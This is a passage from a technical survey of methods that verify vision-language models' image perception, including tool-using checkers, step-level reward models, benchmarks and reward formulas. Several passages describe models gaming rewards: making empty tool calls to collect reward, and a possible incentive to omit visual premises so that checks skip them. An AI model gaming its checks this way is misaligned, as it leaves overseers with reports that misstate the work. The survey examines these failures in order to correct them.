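The researchers also had four other VLMs review the claims the checker had accepted. At least two of the four rejected 8.3% of the chart values and 26.7% of the diagram arrows, but none of the claims that an object was present. The other models can be wrong too, so these are not error rates. They do suggest that self-checking is least reliable for arrows and also doubtful for chart values, where a single misreading can change the answer. The two 8B checkers from different families agreed with each other more than the 2B checker agreed with the larger model from its own family. Switching to a stronger checker may therefore help more than switching to another developer's.

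### Using separate models to check perception

*Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna, 2026) uses outside models to check a VLM's image descriptions. The VLM writes a description of the image, then its reasoning, then an answer. A text-recognition program extracts the words in the image, and another model measures how similar they are in meaning to the description. FG-CLIP, a relative of CLIP, measures how well the description matches the image as a whole. The description has to pass both tests, with thresholds that depend on how much of the image is text.

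If the description passes and the answer matches the gold answer, the VLM trains on the whole response. If only the description passes, the VLM tries the question again with the description in its prompt and trains on the new reasoning if it leads to the gold answer. The method uses supervised training instead of GRPO, and it isn't fully self-rewarding because it relies on gold answers.

Its experiments isolate the value of checking perception. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on language and common-sense questions. Most images in the language set consist of text, while those in the common-sense set show everyday scenes.

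| Responses used for training | Language questions | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 49.76 | 62.42 |
| Correct answer and verified description | 60.66 | 69.45 |
| The same, plus successful second attempts | 64.93 | 72.74 |

Verifying the descriptions added 10.9 points on one set and 7.0 on the other. Both tools contributed. With text recognition as the only tool, the full method scored 61.13 on the language questions and 60.44 on the common-sense ones. With only FG-CLIP, it scored 56.87 and 69.89. The benefit was smaller for the stronger Qwen2-VL-7B, with which the full method beat the best earlier self-training method by 1.9 and 3.7 points on these sets.

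These checks work better for descriptions of scenes than for numbers read from a chart. If the umbrella chart doesn't print the height of each bar, text recognition finds only the labels and the axis numbers. A description that puts March at 60 would match them about as well as one that puts it at 40. FG-CLIP is also unlikely to distinguish the two descriptions, for the same reason CLIP may not in Calibrated Self-Rewarding, so catching the mistake would depend on the gold answer.

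*Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) checks locations instead. The policy writes coordinates for the objects it mentions. A VLM verifier called Argos reads each response and selects suitable scoring functions from a list. It can compare strings for a multiple-choice answer, allow a 5% error for a number, or call vision models for coordinates.

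To check a point labelled "dog", a detector finds a dog in the image and a segmentation model traces its outline. The point scores 1 if it falls inside the outline and 0 otherwise, and the spatial reward is the average over all points. A larger model also scores how well the reasoning supports the answer. Argos then combines the rewards:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{acc}} & \text{if } R_{\text{acc}} < 1 \\[4pt] \dfrac{R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{spatial}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{reasoning}}}{2.1} & \text{if } R_{\text{acc}} = 1 \end{cases}$$

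R_acc is 1 if the answer matches the gold answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the larger model scores the reasoning at 0.8. A correct answer then gets a reward of 0.99 if all its points are on target, 0.75 if half are and 0.51 if none are. A wrong answer gets 0 even if its coordinates are good, so errors by the vision models can't make it score higher than a correct one. As before, the reward depends heavily on the gold answer, and none of the scores comes from the policy.

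Argos can confirm that the policy points to the March bar, but a point inside the bar doesn't indicate its height. If the question is whether the shop sold more than 30 umbrellas in March, a response could point to the right bar, misread it as 60 and still earn nearly full reward for answering "yes". Tan and colleagues also warn that object detectors may fail on charts and maps, so they use a different model to find the points in those images.

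In a small experiment with about 1,500 training examples, adding the spatial reward to the answer reward raised four of eight benchmark scores, lowered three and left one unchanged, for an average gain of 0.2 points. Also adding the reasoning score raised the average by another 0.8 points. The spatial reward may do more to prevent decline than to raise scores. In a separate run with only the answer reward, the policy's coordinates quickly became less accurate, and so did its answers to questions unlike those in training.

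### What tools settle and what they inherit

A tool's output is only as reliable as its input. The table shows this with an example question, whether March umbrella sales brought in 300 dollars.

| Tool | What it can settle | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Code for calculation | Whether 60 × 5 is 300 | Whether the bar reads 60 |
| Text recognition | Which numbers and labels the chart prints, if they are legible | Which bar each number belongs to |
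| Cropping and enlarging | Nothing alone, but it spreads the bar over more visual tokens | Whether the crop shows the right bar and the model reads it correctly |
| Pixel measurement | Where an edge lies relative to the axis marks | Whether it is the edge of the March bar |
| Detector and segmentation model | Whether a point lies on the object they found | Whether that object is the March bar, and how tall it is |
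| Image-text matcher | Whether a description roughly fits the image | Exact values |

A judge can close some of these gaps by combining tools. Text recognition could find the label "March", a detector could find the bar above it, and a program could convert the position of the bar's top edge into a value of 40. But any of these steps can fail, and a program that measures the wrong bar will still return a precise value. *AgentV-RL* (2026), which trains a verifier to use tools, reports that the coverage and reliability of those tools limit the verifier's performance.

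A wrong tool output can also spoil a correct judgment. *ToolGate* (2026) examined cases in which an agent had the right answer before a tool returned something false. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases, or 13.9%. Another VLM decided which outputs were false, so the figure is approximate. Agents usually kept their correct answers, but a judge prompted to rely on tools might do so less often.

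Many tool calls make no difference. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two VLM agents that use code to inspect images in *With Tools or Because of Tools?* One agent, asked what a glove was made of, ran code that only reloaded and displayed the original picture. For one of the agents, 93% of the problems it solved with tools were also solved without them, either by the same agent or by a similar model that had never learned to use tools. For the other agent, the figure was 96%.

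When one of the two agents, DeepEyesV2, called tools, having them corrected 9.3% of its answers and spoiled 9.4%. Guo and colleagues also edited its solutions before it gave its final answer. Deleting only the tool's result changed fewer outcomes than deleting only the call. The other agent depended slightly more on the results. These agents were solving problems, and a judge may use tools better, but a record of the Verifier's tool check is weak evidence that the check affected its verdict.

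*CodeV* (2025) found a similar problem with cropping. On questions that two other agents had answered correctly, the crops contained the relevant object in only 57% of one agent's tool use and 43% of the other's.

Rewards can encourage such empty calls. In early experiments for the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), models learned to make a single tool call whatever the task required, because this was enough to earn the rewards for correct answers and coherent reasoning. The developers added a reward for making about as many calls as an expert would expect. This discourages stopping after one call but doesn't measure what the calls contribute. Agent0-VL's tool term could create a similar incentive if it rewards any correct result. In the worked example, the multiplication 60 × 5 earned 0.5 although it gave no information about the bar.

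*FaithEyes* (2026) rewards useful tool calls instead. After each crop or other image operation, a second copy of the model judges whether the new image helps, and the share of helpful images is part of the reward. This should discourage an agent from reloading the same picture. But it also means the model is judging itself again, since the same model that may misread the March bar as 60 decides whether a crop of that bar is helpful.

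## Can each step be checked against evidence from the image?

Agent0-VL's Verifier chooses which steps to check and which tool to use, so it can rerun a multiplication without checking the value read from the bar chart. Evidence-based critique leaves less to the judge's choice. A separate process extracts facts from the image, and the judge compares the solution's claims with them. If the solution puts the March bar at 60 but the extracted value is 40, the judge has a concrete reason to reject the step.

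### Human labels for every step

To test such a judge, researchers need solutions in which people have marked each step as right or wrong. *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual test, VisualProcessBench. It contains 2,866 solutions, written by models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to mathematical and college-level questions about images. Thirteen annotators, who had the image and the correct answer, labelled 16,585 steps as correct, 7,691 as incorrect and 2,674 as neutral. Neutral steps add no reasoning or information, and the official scoring excludes them.

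Of the remaining steps, 68% are correct, so a judge could reach 68% accuracy by approving everything. The benchmark therefore uses macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect steps:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_1^{\text{correct}} + F_1^{\text{incorrect}}}{2}$$

For incorrect steps, the precision P is the share of rejected steps that are wrong, and the recall R is the share of wrong steps that the judge rejects. A judge that approves everything scores 81.2 on correct steps and 0 on incorrect ones, or 40.6 overall. InternVL2.5-8B, an open VLM, came close to this, scoring 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on incorrect ones.

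### What a trained step judge misses

The same team trained a judge with eight billion parameters, also called VisualPRM, on about 400,000 solutions. To label the steps automatically, a model continued the solution 16 times from each step, and the step counted as correct if at least one continuation reached the gold answer. This method can label a misreading as correct. After "the March bar reads 60", one of the 16 continuations might correct the value to 40 and reach the gold answer of 200 dollars.

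VisualPRM scored 62.0 on VisualProcessBench, slightly above GPT-4o's 60.3. In *TIM-PRM*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined a random sample of VisualPRM's wrong verdicts by hand and classified 57 failures. In 20 of them, the largest single category, the step described the image wrongly and VisualPRM didn't notice. Another 25 were low scores for correct first steps or correct last steps, which the researchers attribute to the automatic labels.

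In *RelPRM*, Gui, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured the visual weakness more directly. For each of 100 questions from VisualProcessBench, they wrote a correct and an incorrect version of one calculation and of one statement about the image. VisualPRM gave the correct calculation the higher score in 95% of pairs, but the correct statement about the image in only 64%, where guessing would give about 50%. In one triangle problem, changing the result of 20 cos 60° from 10 to 11 lowered the step's score from 0.818 to 0.037. Wrongly calling the side next to the marked angle "opposite" raised the score from 0.924 to 0.963, even though the model had the image of the triangle.

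### Asking an open question

Kuang and colleagues argue that judges tend to agree with the step they are checking. If a step describes a graph as a parabola, the question "Is it a parabola?" suggests an answer. Their system, TIM-PRM, is designed to ask "What is the shape of the graph?" instead and compare the reply with the step.

The judge first writes a plan of what it needs to verify. If it needs a visual fact, it sends one or more open questions to a second VLM, which receives the image but not the solution. The judge then compares the reply with the step and labels the step correct, neutral or incorrect. In one example, a solution added up a product's sales in four stores, using values from a coloured table. The judge asked for the four values, received 119, 177, 116 and 159, and confirmed the total of 571.

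Training helped the smaller judge more on VisualProcessBench. The 2B version of TIM-PRM scored 60.3, compared with 51.1 for the untrained Qwen3-VL-2B, while the 8B version scored 61.7, compared with 61.1 for the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B. The 8B version improved more on a harder measure, finding the first incorrect step in a solution, where the score rose from 17.2 to 26.4.

These results don't establish that open questions are better than leading ones, because Kuang and colleagues didn't test a version of TIM-PRM that asks leading questions, or one trained in the same way but without questions. They did find that giving ten times as much weight to training examples that contained errors raised the 2B judge's score from 56.7 to 60.3, over a third of its total gain. When they changed the model that answers the questions, the score was 58.6 with a 2B model, 60.7 with an 8B model and 60.3 with a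 30B model.

The 58.6 is encouraging for self-judging because the model that answered the questions was no larger than the judge. But the judge had learned from examples written by a 30B model, so it wasn't relying only on its own abilities. In their work on MOTIVE, Zhu and colleagues had an untrained model write its own checking questions, and more questions led to lower accuracy.

In the TIM-PRM paper, Kuang and colleagues give VisualPRM-8B a score of 55.9 instead of 62.0. They count neutral steps as correct, while the official scoring excludes them. This may account for part of the gap, because many neutral steps probably just restate the question, and VisualPRM tends to score such steps too low. The threshold for approval also affects the score. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *VRPRM*, reran VisualPRM with its official code and threshold and got 62.2. TIM-PRM's 8B version scores 61.7,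 which is 5.8 points above VisualPRM under Kuang and colleagues' scoring but isn't directly comparable with scores from the official method.

### Listing the visual premises

A judge that asks questions about individual steps has to go back to the image repeatedly. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV), which reads the image only once. EVPV has the policy list its claims about what the image shows.

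Next to each step, the policy writes the visual premise on which the step depends, or "null" if there is none. An extractor, a 7B VLM trained for this task, separately turns the image and question into a list of facts. A fact can be a number, such as a length or a table entry, a relation, such as two lines being parallel, or a description of how the parts of a figure fit together. Each fact carries a confidence between 0 and 1. A matching rule then gives every premise a support score p, and the reliability of the whole solution is roughly the geometric mean of the M scores:

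$$r = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{M}(p_j+\epsilon)\right)^{1/M}$$

The constant ε is one millionth and prevents a product of exactly zero. Suppose the umbrella solution lists three premises: the third bar is March, the axis counts umbrellas, and the March bar is at 60. If their support scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.02, the reliability is 0.26. An ordinary average would be 0.62 and would obscure the weak support for the third premise. If the solution reads the bar correctly and the last score is 0.90, the reliability is 0.92.

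A separate step judge gives each step a base reward between −1 and 1. EVPV multiplies the rewards of visually dependent steps by a gate and leaves the others alone:

$$\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r-\tau)}}$$

The researchers set the threshold τ to 0.5 and the sharpness β to 10. The results below for the two solutions use a base reward of 0.8, which is assumed here for illustration.

| Support for the March reading | Reliability | Gate | Reward of each visual step |
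|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

To choose among several solutions, EVPV rescales the step rewards to between 0 and 1 and takes their geometric mean. If each solution has two visual steps and one calculation, all with base rewards of 0.8, the solution with the misreading scores 0.63 and the one with the correct reading scores 0.90. Without the gate, both would score 0.90.

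The gate can also weaken a correct penalty. Suppose the judge gives the step −0.8 for the misreading. The gate shrinks that penalty to −0.07, which raises the solution's total from 0.43 to 0.61. In this example, the total is still lower than the correct solution's.

### Do the facts help, or the gate?

The EVPV researchers trained a 7B step judge, EVPV-PRM, which scored 67.5 on VisualProcessBench. They also attached EVPV to six existing models that they had prompted to judge steps.

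| Judge | Alone | With EVPV | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.5 | 65.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.2 | 60.0 | 2.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 62.8 | 64.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.1 | 68.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 58.2 | 59.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 54.3 | 0.7 |

The gate can't explain these gains, because a step counts as correct if its reward is above zero, and multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes its sign. But the judges also received the extracted facts in their prompts, which could change their verdicts. The paper reports that EVPV-PRM's score varies slightly with τ, between 66.7 and 67.5, which shouldn't happen under the scoring it describes. None of the published ablations removes only the gate.

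Qwen3-VL-235B gained a lot even though it wrote the extractor's training examples. A 7B extractor is unlikely to read images more accurately than the model that produced its training examples, so the larger model may already have been able to read many of these facts but not used them when it judged. However, it had the correct solutions when it wrote the examples, which may have made the facts in them more accurate than those it reads without the solutions.

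Removing the image, the facts or both from EVPV-PRM gives a clearer picture of what each contributes.

| What the judge receives | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Image and extracted facts | 67.5 |
| Image only | 62.1 |
| Extracted facts only | 54.9 |
| Neither | 48.2 |

With neither the image nor the structured facts, the judge does about as well as guessing. The facts add roughly six points with or without the image, and the image adds more. Replacing the structured facts with an ordinary caption gave a score of 63.4, so most of the facts' benefit came from giving the judge separate facts to compare with a claim.

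The accuracy of the facts matters too. Every judge's score fell steadily as the researchers altered more of the facts, though small amounts of noise did little harm. Shuffling the facts so that they no longer matched the right objects lowered EVPV-PRM's score to 59.8, below its score with no facts. Deleting facts from the list lowered it to 35.8. A judge may take a fact's absence from the list as evidence that a claim is false.

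The gate can affect best-of-N selection, which depends on the size of the rewards. The table gives each judge's average accuracy over six benchmarks when choosing among eight solutions.

| Policy | Single answer | Chosen by VisualPRM | Chosen by EVPV-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 36.7 | 45.1 | 46.4 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 41.1 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 48.5 | 54.1 | 58.3 |

These averages come from the individual benchmark scores. The paper's own overall figures are lower, apparently because some carry over averages that include a seventh benchmark. VisualPRM's individual scores match those in its original paper, so the two judges probably didn't choose from the same solutions. EVPV prompts the policy for premises and varied lines of reasoning, which may have produced better solutions.

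EVPV-PRM's advantage wasn't greatest where the image mattered most. In the version of the MathVerse benchmark that puts the entire problem inside the image, VisualPRM led by 6.3 points with the 8B policy and 6.6 points with the 26B policy, while EVPV-PRM led by 1.0 point with the 38B policy.

### Recording observations before judging

MJ1, the small judge from Kumar and colleagues, extracts its own evidence. To compare two responses, it describes the images, lists the claims in each response, checks the claims against its descriptions, applies the evaluation criteria, and scores each response from 1 to 10, always in that order. The researchers put the description first because a model's attention to an image tends to weaken as it writes more text.

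They tested this order on an untrained model with 500 comparisons for each task. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on judging image edits and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. The second gain is small for a test of this size. After training, MJ1 scored 76.4% on the full reasoning task, up from 57.3% for the model it started from but below Gemini 3 Pro. Its slight lead over Gemini 3 Pro on the four-task average comes from judging generated and edited images.

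MJ1's training rewards the judge for a correct preference, the right format and consistency. To measure consistency, the researchers swap responses A and B in the prompt and in the judge's notes, then have the judge write its evaluation and scores again. It earns the reward if it still prefers the same response after the swap. Before they added this reward, the judge chose A about twice as often as B, but afterwards it chose them about equally often.

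Swapping the responses changes their order but not the images, so it tests for position bias. A judge that always prefers the longer response would pass every time without looking at an image. Kumar and colleagues found that consistency fell when they gave the untrained judge the wrong images, which suggests that consistency has some connection with visual evidence. But they acknowledge that a model could learn to write consistent notes that have nothing to do with the image. They also don't report results for a trained version without the fixed order or for one without the consistency reward, so it isn't clear how much either contributed to the final score.

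MJ1's observations are less independent than EVPV's facts, because EVPV's extractor never receives the solution. MJ1's judge writes its observations first, but its prompt already contains both responses, so a false claim in either one can influence the observations. BIRCH has a similar weakness.

### Teaching the judge with edited images

A judge might learn to compare claims with the image without any separate evidence. Gui and colleagues generated simple scenes with a program that knows where every object is. They then edited a scene so that a statement about it changed from true to false, while the wording stayed the same. For example, "E is left of R" becomes false when R moves to the other side of E. Their judge, RelPRM, learns from pairs of such images with the loss

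$$\ell = \max\bigl(0,\ m-(z_{+}-z_{-})\bigr)$$

Here z₊ is the judge's score (as log-odds) for the statement with the image that makes it true, z₋ is the score with the image that makes it false, and m is the required margin. Because the statement is the same in both cases, a judge that relies on plausibility gives both the same score and incurs a loss of m. Training thus uses the kind of controlled change needed to identify an evaluation hallucination. Another loss penalizes changes in the score when an edit is unrelated to the statement.

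The program also draws versions of each scene that fade out distracting objects. If the judge's verdict on the simplified image is correct and better than its verdict on the full image, training moves the full-image verdict towards the simplified-image one. Once trained, RelPRM needs only the original image and the solution.

On the 100 test questions, RelPRM ranked the correct visual statement higher in 82% of pairs, up from VisualPRM's 64%. It still made more errors on visual statements than on calculations, where it ranked the correct one higher in 97% of pairs. It also improved on VisualProcessBench, scoring 66.2, which is useful evidence because the benchmark's problems are much more varied than the generated scenes.

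VRPRM reached a macro-F1 of 69.2 on VisualProcessBench, 1.7 points above EVPV-PRM, without extracted facts or edited images. The judge, based on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, writes one analysis of the image and the whole solution, then labels each step with a single token. It scored 42.5 before training and 65.5 when it skipped the analysis. The result shows that a judge can match evidence-based systems on this benchmark by learning to reason about the image in words, but not that this method is better, because Chen and colleagues used a newer base model than EVPV-PRM's. Macro-F1 combines errors of every kind, so it is unknown how much of the judge's improvement comes from catching misreadings of the image.

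### Step checks during training

Most of these systems judge finished solutions. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, used a step judge to train a policy. Their judge, Perceval, goes through the claims about the image one by one and returns the exact words of any that are false. GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage Â. The new method lowers it for the tokens that Perceval flags:

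$$\hat{A}'_t = \hat{A} - \alpha\, m_t\, |\hat{A}|$$

Here m_t is 1 for a flagged token and 0 otherwise, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one of four answers to the umbrella question is right. Its advantage is +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. With α at 0.5, the words "the March bar reads 60" in a wrong answer have an advantage of −0.87, so training discourages them more than the correct multiplication that follows. If the right answer also contains a false remark about February, that remark gets +0.87 instead of +1.73.

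The remark therefore still becomes more likely. Since α can't exceed 1, the advantage of a false claim in a correct answer never falls below zero. This protects correct answers from Perceval's mistakes, but it also means training never actively discourages a false description in a correct answer.

For a 3B policy, the method beat ordinary GRPO by about 4% on searching for objects in large images, 3% on mathematics and charts, and 1% on other perception-heavy questions. Min and colleagues applied the penalties only to perception questions, so better perception seems to have helped with mathematics and charts too. The method still relied on external supervision, because Perceval learned from annotations by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gold answers determined the sign of each advantage.

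Perceval can also help a model after training. When it flags a claim, the system deletes that claim and everything after it, then has the model continue from the remaining text. Min and colleagues report consistent gains over majority voting.

### Where the evidence fails

Any fixed matching rule will let some errors through and reject some correct readings. EVPV accepts a number if it differs from the extracted one by less than 15% of the claimed value. If the extractor correctly finds 40 and the solution says 47, the difference is 14.9%, so the reading gets full support and an answer of 235 dollars goes unchallenged. A correct premise can also fail because of its wording. For two object names to match, at least half of their distinct words must appear in both. "March bar" and "umbrellas sold in March" share only one word out of five, so the rule would treat them as different things.

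A premise with no match gets a support score of 0. If two other premises score 0.95 and 0.90, reliability falls to about 0.01, and the gate reduces the rewards for all the visual steps to almost nothing, even the well-supported ones. This can happen even when the policy has read everything correctly, because the extractor can miss facts. In a human check of 534 images, it found 91.5% of the facts needed for a solution. If a solution depends on three such facts and the omissions are independent, the extractor will miss at least one 23% of the time. The EVPV paper acknowledges that one local misreading can affect the whole solution and suggests calculating reliability separately for each step.

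The extractor also listed facts that the image didn't support, about 18% overall and 26% for relations. Reading the image only once makes such an error more damaging during training, because every solution to the question is checked against the same false evidence. Suppose the extractor reads the March bar as 60, and the policy answers 200 dollars three times and 300 once. The gate mutes the visual steps in the three right answers and keeps them in the wrong one. If GRPO used only those rewards, the wrong answer would get an advantage of +1.73 and each right answer would get −0.58.

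Asking about individual steps takes more computation, but it can target the relevant detail. TIM-PRM's 8B version sends questions for about 21% of steps. For eight solutions of 9.4 steps each, the average length in VisualProcessBench, that makes about 16 queries to a second VLM, compared with one extraction for EVPV. Separate questions could also produce different errors instead of repeating one. But if the same model answers all of them, it may still repeat its misreading, as Jin and colleagues' medical VLMs often did. Writing out an analysis also takes time. VRPRM takes about 2.1 seconds per solution, compared with 0.4 for VisualPRM.

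TIM-PRM and EVPV both use more than one model. TIM-PRM normally relies on a 30B model to answer its questions, and EVPV uses a separately trained extractor. If one VLM acted as policy, extractor and judge and repeated the same misreading of the image, the premise would match the extracted fact and the gate would stay open.

EVPV also relies on the policy to list its visual premises. In a human check of 1,780 steps, the policies left out 5.9% of the premises they should have listed. The 8B policy omitted 10.6% and the 38B policy 1.2%, so most omissions look like failures to follow instructions. But none of these policies had trained on EVPV's rewards, which would create an incentive to omit premises. Suppose a step gives the value of the March bar as 60, but the extractor finds 40. The step gets almost no reward if the policy lists that premise, but keeps its full reward of 0.8 if the policy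 marks the step "null". The researchers argue that a separate step judge reduces this incentive, but that judge would have to catch the misreading without help from the gate. They propose using an outside detector to identify steps that depend on the image, so that the policy no longer decides which claims EVPV checks.
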